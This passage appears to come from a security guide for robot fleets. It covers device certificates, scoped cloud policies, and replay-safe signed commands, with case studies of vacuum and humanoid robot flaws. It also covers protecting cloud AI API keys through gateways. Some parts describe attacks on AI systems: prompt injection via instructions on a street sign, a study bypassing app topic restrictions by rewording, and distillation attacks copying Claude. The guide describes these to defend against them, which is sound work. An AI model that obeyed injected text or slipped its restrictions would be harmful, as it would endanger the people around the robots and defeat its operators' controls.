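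Next, the robot registers by sending its serial number and public key in a request signed with its private key. A station on the production line checks the request, and the vendor's certificate authority issues a certificate in the name of, say, robot 1,417. The vendor's cloud records the name, certificate and owner in a registry. Only the production line should be able to register robots, or an attacker could enrol a laptop as robot 2,001. The registry should end up with 2,000 robots, each with its own certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has automatic checks for weak keys and for certificates shared by several devices.

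From then on the robot connects with mutual TLS, in which the device also proves its identity with its own certificate. This adds three steps to an ordinary TLS connection:

1. The server asks for the robot's certificate when it sends its own.
2. The robot checks the server's certificate, sends its own, and signs all the messages so far with its private key.
3. The server checks the robot's certificate and signature, then looks up the robot in the registry to see whether the certificate is still active.

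The signed messages include the public values that both sides chose for this connection, so an attacker can't log in by replaying a recording of an earlier connection. The private key never crosses the network, whereas a robot has to send an API key with every request.

### The Shark vacuum case

SharkNinja's robot vacuums already had individual certificates. The vacuums exchanged messages with their owners' phones through a message broker at AWS, which keeps a "shadow" for each device, a cloud document that records the device's state and passes on instructions. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the shadow to a private inbox.

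A researcher who publishes as tokay0 opened a Shark vacuum he had bought and reached its storage through a debug connection that required no password. The vacuum's private key and certificate were stored there as ordinary files. The Hacker News reported that the policy attached to the certificate did not limit it to that vacuum. Anyone with the certificate could read messages from every Shark device in the same AWS region and write to their device shadows.

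CyberInsider (2026) notes that an attacker would need to know or guess a victim's serial number. This requirement gave little protection, because the messages tokay0 could read contained the serial numbers.

Attackers could do more than read messages, because many vacuums also ran any operating-system command that arrived in a certain field of their shadow. tokay0 tested this on a second model he had bought as a target. He gained full control of it and watched its camera feed while it drove around. An attacker could also have read the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored unencrypted.

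He then watched one AWS region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these devices, 673,816 (44%) sent a type of reply that he took to mean they accept commands. These are devices he observed, not devices he compromised. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, describes the replies as answers to a "command probe", which would mean that tokay0 had sent messages to strangers' vacuums, but The Hacker News says he tested the method only on vacuums he had bought.

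tokay0 counted 673,816 vacuums in the one region he watched. The total is probably higher, but his count doesn't establish the millions of vulnerable vacuums claimed in his post's headline. He said he couldn't tell how many certificates had the broad policy, but an attacker needs only one of them to reach every vacuum in the region that accepts commands. The vacuum he took over had a correctly limited certificate of its own, which didn't protect it.

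The two outlets disagree about that vacuum's firmware. The Hacker News says it was several years newer than the first vacuum's, and tokay0 concluded that SharkNinja had corrected the policy for later products without replacing it on older ones. CyberInsider says the firmware was older, which would mean SharkNinja introduced the mistake later. The Hacker News's account is more embarrassing for the company, since it would already have known how to write a safe policy.

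AWS has an audit check for this mistake. *Amazon IoT policies overly permissive* rates it "critical" and warns that someone with a compromised certificate could read or change the shadows of all of a customer's devices. Either SharkNinja didn't run the check or nobody acted on the result.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | tokay0 contacts SharkNinja |
| 11 March | He sends the details, and the company confirms receipt the next day |
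| 27 April | SharkNinja tells him the report is under review |
| 11 June | He asks for a CVE number and gets no answer before he publishes |
| 3 July | SharkNinja promises to send a confirmed completion date by 10 July, but no email arrives |
| 13 July | He publishes his findings without the attack scripts |
| 20 July | SharkNinja fixes the flaw, according to Rogerson |

SharkNinja fixed the flaw 131 days after receiving the details and one week after they became public. Owners couldn't fix it themselves because the policy was in SharkNinja's cloud account, which also meant the company could correct it without updating any vacuums.

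Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had attacked customers this way. Any evidence would be in the cloud logs, which outsiders can't see. SharkNinja said it had "completely addressed" the flaw, but its statement doesn't mention the command feature. If the vacuums still have that feature, an intruder in SharkNinja's systems could use it.

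### Broad and scoped permissions

A broker needs rules for connecting, publishing, subscribing and receiving. The table applies AWS's advice to the example fleet.

| Action | Broad policy | Policy scoped to robot 1,417 |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | Under any name | Only as robot 1,417, with that robot's certificate |
| Publish | To any robot's topics | Only to robot 1,417's status topic |
| Subscribe | To every robot's topics | Only to robot 1,417's commands |
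| Receive | Anything it has subscribed to | The same |

The last row can stay broad because a robot receives only messages from topics it was allowed to subscribe to.

One policy can replace 2,000 if it contains a placeholder for the robot's name, which the broker fills in for each connection. AWS offers a placeholder for the client ID, but the device chooses that name when it connects. A rule that lets each device connect under its own client ID therefore lets any device use any name. AWS treats such a rule as equivalent to having no restriction, unless the policy also requires that the certificate belongs to the device with that name.

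The safer placeholder is the device's name in the registry. AWS's *Thing policy variables* explains that the broker finds this name through the certificate the device presents. But if the vendor attaches one certificate to several devices, the broker relies on the client ID to tell them apart, so each robot needs its own certificate. AWS's *Connect and publish policy examples* shows a short policy of this kind, which admits only registered devices and lets each publish only to a topic with its own name.

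A vendor that has already shipped a broad policy can replace it in the cloud. The new version applies at once to every certificate that uses the policy, so a typo could disconnect the whole fleet. The vendor should first try the new version on a few test robots, and keep the old one ready in case robots can't connect.

Some messages have to pass between robots. For example, robot 1,417 might report roadworks so that others can avoid the street. To do this, it needs permission to publish to a shared hazard topic, and a thief with its credential could report false roadworks all over the city. Other robots should use these reports as hints for route planning, and never as a reason to ignore their own sensors.

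Robots use cloud services other than the broker, such as storage for error logs. AWS's *Role alias overly permissive* describes how a device can exchange its certificate for short-lived credentials to use these services. Those credentials need their own limits, because even a perfect broker policy doesn't stop a robot from opening every other robot's log files.

An assessor can check these limits with two test robots. The assessor uses the first robot's credential to try to connect under the second robot's name, read its messages, write to its command topic and open its files. Every attempt should fail. The assessor should repeat the test with each older robot model, since old certificates may still have an old policy.

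### Checking who owns the robot

People control robots through accounts, so the server also has to check that a robot belongs to an account before letting that account control it. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, discovered that DJI's servers weren't doing this when he tried to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Fortune (2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched their camera feeds, switched on their microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

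Unitree's cloud also gave out robot keys without checking who owned the robot. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme found this flaw, known as UniBLEed, in May 2026. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) explains that a G1 humanoid sends its encrypted key over Bluetooth to any nearby device that requests it. Only Unitree's cloud can decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone logged in to a free Unitree account.

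The key let Laflamme use the robot's protected Bluetooth functions. Other flaws in its firmware then gave him full control, and a hijacked G1 could attack other G1s in Bluetooth range. He tested this on two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse.

Unitree added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000. The flaws inside the robot are harder to fix. On 27 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release fixed them. Owners could still recover their own robots' keys, so a seller could save the key and perhaps use it after the sale. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) adds that nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws.

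Unitree's cloud had another problem before UniBLEed. In December 2025, at an event of CCC, a German hacker association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported a flaw in the company's cloud management services that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

Websites for staff and dealers also need ownership checks, which are easy to forget because only trusted people are supposed to use these sites. If a carmaker lets dealers unlock any car by typing in its registration number, one stolen dealer password can open every car, however well each car protects its own key. The carmaker should give each dealer access only to the cars it is servicing, and end that access when the customer collects the car.

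The accounts of the delivery fleet's support staff pose a similar risk, because an account that can command all 2,000 robots is far more useful to an attacker than any single robot's credential. The vendor could limit each employee to the robots in one city and require a second person's approval for any command to more than 20 robots.

### Replayed and forged commands

An attacker doesn't need a credential if a robot accepts recorded commands. In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can resend a message without being able to read it.

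*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a four-legged robot whose control link had no encryption or authentication. Operators can connect to the robot over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. An attacker could record traffic between the robot and its control tablet, imitate the tablet and send any valid command. INCIBE rated the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10.

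The link is based on MAVLink, a widely used drone protocol. MAVLink's current version has an optional signature that includes a timestamp, so Ghost Robotics may not need to design its own protection.

Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more flaws, this time in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. Someone with a modified app could join an operator's session unnoticed and watch the video. An attacker on the local network could also disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. Neither advisory lists a fix, and both report no known attacks.

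TLS protects a robot from replayed messages within a connection and proves it has reached the real broker. But the broker only passes on messages, and TLS doesn't show who wrote them. The Shark vacuums received commands like tokay0's from SharkNinja's genuine broker, so a better certificate check wouldn't have helped them. The robot therefore has to authenticate the command as well as the connection.

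In the example fleet, the operations server can sign every command with its private key. Each command contains the name of the robot it is for, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number that the server uses only once. Here the nonce is a counter that goes up by one with each command. The robot makes these checks before it acts:

1. The signature is valid, so nobody has forged or changed the command.
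2. The command names this robot, so it isn't a recording of one sent to another robot.
3. The expiry time hasn't passed.
4. The counter is higher than in the last command the robot accepted.
5. The command is on a short list, such as "return to depot" or "wait here".

The signature alone wouldn't stop a replay, since a recorded command still has a valid signature. The expiry time also helps when there is no attacker. Brokers often store messages for offline devices, so a robot could reconnect after an hour and receive an old order to cross the road. The counter blocks repeats within the permitted time, including messages a broker delivers twice by mistake. The robot must save the counter so it survives a restart. The short list limits what an intruder in the operations server can do, because even a correctly signed message can't make the robot run an arbitrary program.

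If the robot's clock is unreliable, the robot can send the server a fresh random number and accept only a signed command that includes it. This adds one trip across the network, so it suits rare and dangerous commands, such as unlocking the parcel compartment.

The server needs similar protection against replayed requests. If it accepts signed requests dated up to 30 seconds before or after its own clock, it has to store each request's nonce for 60 seconds to detect a second copy. At 67 requests a second and 16 bytes per nonce, this takes about 64 KB of memory.

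### Renewal, revocation and resale

A thief can use a stolen ten-year certificate until it expires, but a short-lived one can expire while the robot is in a warehouse. Giving each robot two certificates can avoid this problem. The factory certificate lasts for the robot's whole life, and the robot uses it only to request a working certificate. The working certificate is valid for 90 days, and the robot renews it with a new key pair when 30 days are left, which comes to about 33 renewals a day across the fleet. A robot that comes out of storage with an expired working certificate uses its factory certificate to get a new one.

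A stolen robot that stays online will keep renewing its certificate until somebody reports the theft, so expiry alone is not enough. The vendor also needs to be able to revoke a certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires.

The vendor has to revoke both the working certificate and the factory certificate. If it revokes only the working one, the robot can use its factory certificate to get another. The broker must also close any open connection, because mutual TLS checks the certificate only when the connection starts. Short-lived tokens that the robot has already received may remain valid until they expire, so a thief could keep using a 15-minute token for up to 15 minutes.

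When an owner sells a robot, its identity should stay the same while its permissions change. The seller first releases the robot in the app. The cloud then removes the link to the seller's account, cancels the seller's tokens and deletes stored maps and pictures. The robot erases its own copies and creates a new working key. Finally, the buyer presses a button on the robot to prove that it is in front of them, and the cloud links it to the buyer's account. Any key that the seller could have saved, such as a Bluetooth key, has to change too.

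If the seller forgets to release the robot, the buyer will ask customer support to do it. A thief might make the same request, so support staff should check the list of stolen robots and ask the registered owner before they agree. When a robot is scrapped, the vendor should revoke both certificates, since someone may buy it for parts.

### How many robots one stolen credential reaches

| Design | Robots the thief can reach | What the vendor has to change |
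|---|---|---|
| The same key on every robot | 2,000 | The key on all 2,000 robots |
| Individual certificates with broad permissions | 2,000 | One cloud policy and the stolen robot's certificates |
| Individual certificates with scoped permissions | 1 | The stolen robot's certificates |

The figures for the first two designs assume that a single broker serves the whole fleet. If the vendor used four separate brokers with 500 robots each, a certificate with broad permissions would give access to only 500. The Shark certificates had a similar limit, since each worked in only one AWS region. A shared Bluetooth key gives access only to robots within radio range, unless one hijacked robot can attack the next.

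The vendor can correct a broad policy in minutes once somebody has found the mistake, but recovering from a stolen shared key is much harder. The vendor can't cancel the key without cutting off all 2,000 robots. Sending out a new key protected by the old one isn't safe either, because the thief has the old key and may be able to use it to get the new one. If a technician has to spend half an hour at each robot, the repair takes 1,000 hours.

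Suppose, for illustration, that thieves obtain the credentials of 1 robot in 1,000 each year. Over ten years the vendor can expect about 20 thefts. If the robots share keys or have broad permissions, the first theft exposes the whole fleet. Scoped permissions limit the exposure to the 20 stolen robots, which the thieves had physical access to anyway.

### What to do after a theft

The vendor should write down the steps in advance and let the night shift carry them out without asking a manager.

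1. **Limit the robot.** The operations team switches it to a policy that lets it report its location and nothing else. If nobody needs the location, the team revokes both certificates immediately. A thief can fake location reports, so the team shouldn't keep the connection open for more than a day or so.
2. **Cancel everything else it could use.** This includes its tokens, its SIM card and its access to the cloud AI service. The attestation server also stops sending it model keys.
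3. **Read the logs.** The security team looks for attempts to use other robots' names or topics, starting from the last time someone saw the robot in its normal place. If any attempt succeeded, the permissions are too broad, and the team corrects the policy before doing anything else.
4. **Work out what data was on it.** If it held pictures or addresses, EU data protection law generally requires the operator to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the people concerned are unlikely to be at risk. A flaw that exposes the whole fleet may also start the 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act.
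5. **Treat a recovered robot as hostile.** A technician inspects the hardware, reinstalls all the software and registers new keys. If the factory key can't be replaced, the robot doesn't rejoin the fleet.

The third step works only if the broker logs refused attempts as well as successful ones, and keeps the logs long enough. A robot could disappear from a depot over a holiday weekend, so a log that covers only 24 hours may miss the theft. If each robot sends one status message a minute for 8 hours a day, the fleet produces 960,000 log entries a day. At 200 bytes each, 90 days of entries take about 17 GB.

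The vendor should rehearse the procedure once a year with a test robot and measure how long the robot's credentials keep working after someone reports it stolen.

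## Using cloud AI APIs without exposing keys

A robot can log in to its vendor's cloud without revealing its private key, but AI providers usually identify a customer by an API key. If the vendor stores this API key on its robots, anyone who takes one apart can use the cloud model at the vendor's expense.

### Why a key on a device is public

The robot's software needs the API key in readable form to add it to a request. TLS hides the key from strangers on the network but not from someone who has the robot. That person can read the key from memory, or make the robot trust their own certificate authority and decrypt its traffic. A key in a phone app can be extracted in the same ways.

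Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, measured how often this works. They found 5,619 iPhone apps with AI features in the US App Store in October 2025, drew a random sample of 1,092, and kept the 444 whose AI features testers could use without paying. The testers sent a question through each app on their own phones and recorded the decrypted traffic. The team then resent each captured request with a different question to see whether the AI service would answer.

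It answered for 282 of the 444 apps (64%). Of these, 54 sent a provider's key in plain text, 92 used a server that required no login, and 136 sent a login token that the team could reuse. A stolen token normally works only until it expires, which limits the risk from the last group, but 30 of the 136 tokens still worked after 90 days, including one valid for 100 years. Counting only those 30 along with the first two groups gives 176 apps, or 40%.

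The team had warned the developers before the 90-day retest, when it confirmed access to 66 of the 282 apps (23%). The abstract's figure of 72% still exploitable includes apps whose servers had disappeared or returned errors. Half of the affected apps had 16 user ratings or fewer, so these figures are a poor guide to established robot makers.

Disguising the key doesn't help much. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) examined 181 Android apps by hand and found 25 that encrypted requests or calculated login tokens inside the app. For 11 of these, the researchers made the app's own code produce the tokens, which saved them most of the work of decoding the scheme. An automated search of 2,950 apps found 65 with working credentials in the code. In another 13, the key appeared only while the app was running, because the developer had disguised it or sent it from a server.

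A vendor should search both the source code and the finished firmware for keys. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of websites, found that most leaks arose during the build process, which turns source code into the finished product, so a scan of the source code would miss them.

### Old map keys that opened Gemini

A key can also gain access to new services after the device has left the factory. For over a decade, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps weren't secret and could go in public web pages. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, accepts keys of the same type. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by the security firm Truffle Security in February 2026, reports that when someone switched on the Gemini API in a cloud project, the project's existing unrestricted keys began to work for Gemini too, without any warning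 to the owner.

Leon's team searched a public archive of about 700 terabytes of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live API keys that gave access to Gemini. One had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023. Someone who copied such a key could run up charges or read files the project's owner had uploaded.

Google first replied that this behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug after seeing examples from its own websites. It began blocking leaked keys from accessing Gemini and said new keys from AI Studio, its developer tool, would work only for Gemini by default. When the disclosure period ended on 19 February 2026, Leon had not seen a fix for the underlying problem.

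CloudSEK, another security firm, then checked the 10,000 most-installed Android apps and found 32 such keys in 22 of them. One key gave access to a list of audio files, probably speech recordings from users of a language-learning app. That is 0.2% of the apps checked, far below the 64% that Gao and colleagues found. But CloudSEK looked for one kind of key in popular apps of every sort, while Gao and colleagues chose apps for their AI features and also counted open servers and reusable tokens.

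Unrestricted API keys are a risk for a fleet that has to last ten years. If all 2,000 robots carry an unrestricted map key from 2026 and an engineer tries out an AI service in the same cloud project in 2029, the key on every robot could then also work for the AI service. The vendor should restrict each key to the services it needs and keep AI services in a separate project.

### Three ways to reach the cloud model

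If the key is stored on the robot, the robot adds it to each request and sends the request straight to the provider. The provider checks the key, runs the model and bills the vendor. This needs no extra server, but the provider can't distinguish the vendor's robots from a thief using the same key on a laptop. OpenAI tells developers never to put a key in a browser or mobile app, and a key is no safer on a robot that travels on pavements.

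The vendor can instead run a gateway, a server that holds the key and passes requests on:

1. The robot connects to the gateway with mutual TLS.
2. The gateway checks that the robot is active and has requests left for the day.
3. The gateway writes the provider's request itself. It takes the picture from the robot and adds the model's name, the instructions, the maximum answer length and the key.
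4. The provider answers the gateway, which checks the answer's format and forwards it to the robot.

The third design gives an identified robot a short-lived token, a credential that expires within minutes or hours and allows only named actions:

1. The robot proves its identity to the vendor's token server.
2. The token server uses its API key to request a token from the provider.
3. The token server sends the token to the robot.
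4. The robot connects directly to the provider until the token expires.

Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes this design for the Live API, which handles continuous conversations. By default, a device has one minute to open a session with its token and 30 minutes to send messages. Google warns that people can still extract these tokens from a device, but the tokens expire quickly and the developer can restrict their use. OpenAI offers similar temporary secrets for its Realtime API. The vendor's server can attach an identifier to each session, such as a code name for the robot.

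| | Key on the robot | Gateway | Short-lived tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily load on the vendor's server | None | 1.92 million requests with 192 GB of pictures | 32,000 token requests |
| If the vendor's server fails | No effect | All planning requests fail | Robots continue until their tokens expire |
| What the vendor's server sees | Nothing | Every picture and answer | When each robot asks for a token |
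| Who can limit each robot | Nobody | The vendor | The provider, within the limits it offers |
| What a thief with one robot gets | The whole fleet's key | One robot's allowance | One robot's tokens, until the vendor stops issuing them |

The token figure assumes a new token every 30 minutes for 8 hours a day.

A gateway is cheap to run at this scale because one ordinary server can handle the traffic. At 67 requests a second and 100 KB per picture, the gateway receives about 53 megabits a second. If it adds 20 milliseconds to an answer that takes two seconds, the extra delay does not affect the stationary robot.

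Lower availability is the bigger drawback of a gateway. If the gateway and the provider each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both work at the same time 99.8% of the time. A robot would then lose about two of its 960 daily requests instead of one. A second gateway in another data centre reduces this loss, unless the same faulty update takes down both gateways.

The example fleet should use a gateway, because the vendor can then count each robot's requests. Tokens are better for live speech or video, where each extra server adds a noticeable delay. But they fit the fleet's traffic poorly, because each robot sends a separate request every 30 seconds instead of keeping a session open.

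The gateway may not need a permanent key either. OpenAI recommends workload identity federation for supported systems, in which a server proves its identity through a trusted service and receives a short-lived access token. The vendor should give the gateway's account only the permissions it needs.

### Gateways that anyone can use

Moving the key to a server helps only if the server checks who is calling. The 92 apps without a login in the iPhone study had moved their keys to servers that did not check this. Android Developers' *Insecure API usage* lists checking that a request comes from the genuine app among the hardest parts of this design. The check is easier for a robot vendor, which can register each robot's key in the factory.

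The gateway must also enforce every limit itself. Some apps that Ibrahim and colleagues studied counted a user's free questions on the phone, where the user could reset the count. Others issued unlimited guest accounts, each with its own free questions. Of the 68 apps that limited the length of a question, 63 enforced the limit only in the app's interface, so the team could send longer questions by contacting the server directly. One developer ignored the team's warning for months, until attackers used the flaw and caused financial losses.

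The gateway's software can also have flaws. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of relays between apps and AI providers, cites an April 2026 advisory about a gateway made by BerriAI, in which an attacker could insert database commands into the step that checks keys. If the gateway is open to the whole internet, anyone can try to exploit such a flaw, so the gateway should require a robot's certificate before its software reads any part of a request.

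An assessor can test the gateway with one robot's genuine request. The gateway should refuse the request if the assessor sends it without the robot's certificate, after the vendor has revoked the certificate, or with a different model or a much longer instruction. It should also refuse the robot's 1,201st request of the day, even if the assessor restarts the robot.

### The Volkswagen leak

Keeping every credential off the device doesn't protect data if the vendor's servers leak. *Unprotected VW Data Exposed Locations Of 800,000 EVs* (Alaniz, December 2024) reported that Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, had left data from electric cars exposed on the internet for several months. A whistleblower had alerted the German magazine Spiegel and a European hacker association.

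The intruders reached the vehicle data without going through a car. An internal Cariad application had web addresses that outsiders could guess. One led to a memory dump, a copy of what the program had in memory, which The Drive reports required no password. The dump contained login details for the Amazon cloud storage where Cariad kept the data.

The storage held data from about 800,000 cars, with precise locations for 460,000 of them. According to PPC Land, the positions of VW and Seat models were accurate to within 10 centimetres. Techzine reports that Spiegel could track more than 30 Hamburg police cars and found the cars of two German politicians. Cariad responded within a day of the warning, and Alaniz found no sign that anyone malicious had used the data.

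A secure chip in every car would have made no difference. The gateway for the delivery robots could fail in the same way, because it holds a credential for the AI provider and handles every picture. The vendor should keep memory dumps off publicly accessible servers and delete them after use. Short-lived credentials help only if they expire before someone finds the dump.

Limiting the credential is more reliable. The gateway's account should be able to send planning requests but not read stored files, so an intruder can't use it to collect old pictures. The vendor can also store less data. A position rounded to 100 metres is enough for a report on battery wear, and it doesn't show which house a car is parked at.

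### What one stolen credential costs

AI providers charge by the token, here meaning a piece of text and not a credential, and count pictures as tokens too. Prices differ between models and change often, so this example assumes $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a planning request uses 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it costs

(1,500 × $2 + 200 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.005

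One robot's 960 daily requests then cost $4.80, and the whole fleet's requests cost $9,600 a day. A daily cap of 1,200 requests per robot leaves 240 for retries after a lost connection.

Suppose instead that all the robots share one uncapped key and the provider limits the vendor to twice the fleet's normal 67 requests a second. A thief could use half of that limit during the day and all of it at night, adding 9.6 million requests a day to the fleet's own.

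| Credential | Requests per day for the thief | Loss in one day | Loss in a three-day weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key, no cap | 9.6 million of normal size | $48,000 | $144,000 |
| One robot, cap on requests only | 1,200 of 1 million input tokens each | $2,400 | $7,200 |
| One robot, caps on requests and size | 1,200 of 2,000 input and 300 output tokens each | $8.40 | $25.20 |

As the second row shows, a thief can put a very large amount of text into one request, so the gateway has to limit the size of the input and the answer as well as the number of requests.

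The loss from the shared key is realistic. CloudSEK collected several cases from public forums, including one in which a stolen key cost a three-person company in Mexico $82,314 in 48 hours. The company usually paid Google $180 a month. The victims reported these losses themselves, but the amounts are similar to an estimate by the security firm Sysdig, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day.

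Billing alerts may come too late. In another of CloudSEK's cases, a developer received an alert at $40 and revoked all his keys within ten minutes. The final bill was $15,400, because Google's billing figures were about 30 hours behind. The gateway should therefore count requests and tokens as they arrive.

OpenAI lets customers set spending controls and rate limits for each project. The vendor should use these as a second barrier in case someone steals the gateway's own credential. If every robot used its full allowance at the largest permitted size, the fleet would spend $16,800 a day, so a limit slightly above that wouldn't interrupt normal work.

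Any cap also gives an attacker a way to stop robots. An attacker who steals one robot's credential can use up its 1,200 requests, and reaching the project's spending limit stops planning for all 2,000 robots. A robot that gets no answer should follow the same rules as during an outage, and the operations team should get an alert when the project reaches, say, 80% of its spending limit.

### Copying a model through its answers

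A thief may want to copy the cloud model's abilities more than to get free answers from it. A few questions are enough to copy a very simple model exactly. Suppose a model calculates a score from two inputs as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. It returns 1 for the inputs (0, 0), so *b* is 1. It returns 3 for (1, 0), so *w*₁ is 2, and 6 for (0, 1), so *w*₂ is 5.

Nobody can solve for billions of weights like this, so the copier trains a second model to imitate the first. The copier sends inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ to the original model *f*, records its answers, and adjusts the weights of the new model *g* to reduce the average difference:

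(1/*n*) Σ *D*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *g*(*x*ᵢ))

*D* measures how far apart two answers are. Training one model to reproduce another's answers is called distillation, and companies often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. An attacker needs fewer questions to copy a model if the service also returns a probability for each possible answer. For example, "cross, 51%" shows that the model was nearly undecided. The gateway should therefore send the robot only the plan, without the probabilities.

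In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations. Anthropic competes with the three companies, and the figures are its own.

If the numbers are right, each account made an average of 667 exchanges. The average account could have made them all in one day without exceeding the fleet's cap of 1,200 requests a day. A limit on each account catches a single heavy user but misses a campaign spread over thousands of accounts. To detect one, a provider has to compare accounts and look for shared payment details, similar questions or traffic that starts and stops at the same time.

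Robot credentials are harder to accumulate than accounts, because each new credential requires another robot. With one stolen robot and a cap of 1,200 answers a day, collecting 16 million answers would take more than 36 years. But a competitor could collect 36,000 answers in a month, which may be enough to copy a narrow task such as how the fleet crosses roads.

The gateway can check for requests from a robot that should be parked, pictures from the wrong city, or many nearly identical pictures. A thief who sends ordinary street scenes at the normal rate would pass all these checks. Those scenes are also the best material for copying the planning model, so monitoring can limit this kind of theft but can't rule it out.

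### Checking the reply before the robot moves

A secure connection shows that the reply came from the right server, but the plan it contains may still be unsafe. The cloud model can misjudge a picture or follow instructions written on a sign in front of the camera. An intruder in the gateway could also change the reply. Telling the model to stay within limits is weak protection. Ibrahim and colleagues bypassed topic restrictions in 28 of the 46 apps that had them, often by rewording a question.

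The robot should therefore accept replies only in a fixed format. For a road crossing, the reply could contain the request's number, an expiry time, one of three actions ("wait", "cross" or "choose another route"), and up to 20 points with the time at which the robot should reach each one. The robot makes these checks:

1. The reply matches the latest request and hasn't expired.
2. It contains every expected field and no others, and every number is within its permitted range.
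3. The first point is close to the robot's present position, and all the points lie within the mapped crossing.
4. The speed and acceleration between points stay within the robot's limits.
5. The robot's own sensors show enough free space to stop.

The fourth check has to calculate speed from the points themselves, regardless of any speed stated elsewhere in the reply. If two points are 2 metres apart and the plan allows half a second between them, the robot would have to travel at 4 metres a second.

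For the fifth check, a robot moving at speed *v* needs a stopping distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *t* is its reaction time and *a* its braking deceleration. At 1.5 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.05 metres. At 3 metres a second it needs 3.6 metres. The robot repeats this check throughout the crossing, since a car may appear after the plan arrives.

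If a plan exceeds a limit, the robot should reject the whole plan and not just reduce the speed. Suppose the model plans to cross a 6-metre road in two seconds, at 3 metres a second, ahead of an approaching car. At its permitted 1.5 metres a second, the robot would take four seconds, so it would be on the road for two seconds longer than planned.

Unlike the Shark vacuums, the robot should also never run text from a reply as a program.

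These checks can't detect every bad plan, because a plan can include a needlessly long route or a wait at an empty road without breaking any of the rules. The robot doesn't have to catch such errors to prevent an accident, so the vendor can find them later by comparing plans across the fleet.

### What the provider keeps

The provider may store the pictures and answers after running the model. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. At 192 GB a day, a provider that kept requests for 30 days would hold about 58 million of the fleet's street pictures (5.8 TB) at any time.

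A court can order a provider to keep data beyond the retention period in its contract. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order also covered API customers without a zero-retention agreement, and OpenAI had to preserve new data until September. The vendor should ask the provider in writing how long it keeps requests, which employees can read them, whether it trains models on them and what happens to them under a court order.

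The provider may keep uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Leon's leaked keys could open these files. The robots should send each picture within the request instead of uploading it first.

Confidential cloud inference protects requests with hardware as well as contracts. The provider runs the model inside a TEE on its servers, and the device checks attestation evidence before it sends anything. Apple introduced a well-known example, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too large for its phones:

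1. The phone receives the public keys of several servers, with signed evidence of the software each one runs.
2. It checks that this software appears in a public log, where outside researchers can inspect each release.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address.
4. A server processes the request, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple designed the servers without remote access that would let its staff read requests.

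Customers of an ordinary service have to trust the provider's promise to delete data. Apple's design lets researchers look for code that breaks this promise, although customers still have to trust Apple's hardware and the people who build and guard it. The servers also can't detect whether a request comes from a thief with a valid credential, and a confidential model can still return a dangerous plan.

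Apple built the system for its own devices, so the robot vendor would need a comparable service from another provider. The vendor would also have to change its gateway. If the robot encrypts pictures for the provider's TEE, the gateway can still count requests and measure their size, but it can't inspect a picture or check an answer. One solution is to run the gateway in a TEE too, as *The proxy knows too much* proposes (a 2026 paper cited in *What the Middleman Delivers*).

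An ordinary service with a short retention period is probably enough for pictures of public streets in which faces are blurred. If the same robots start delivering medicines inside a hospital, the vendor should pay for confidential inference and have the robot check each answer.
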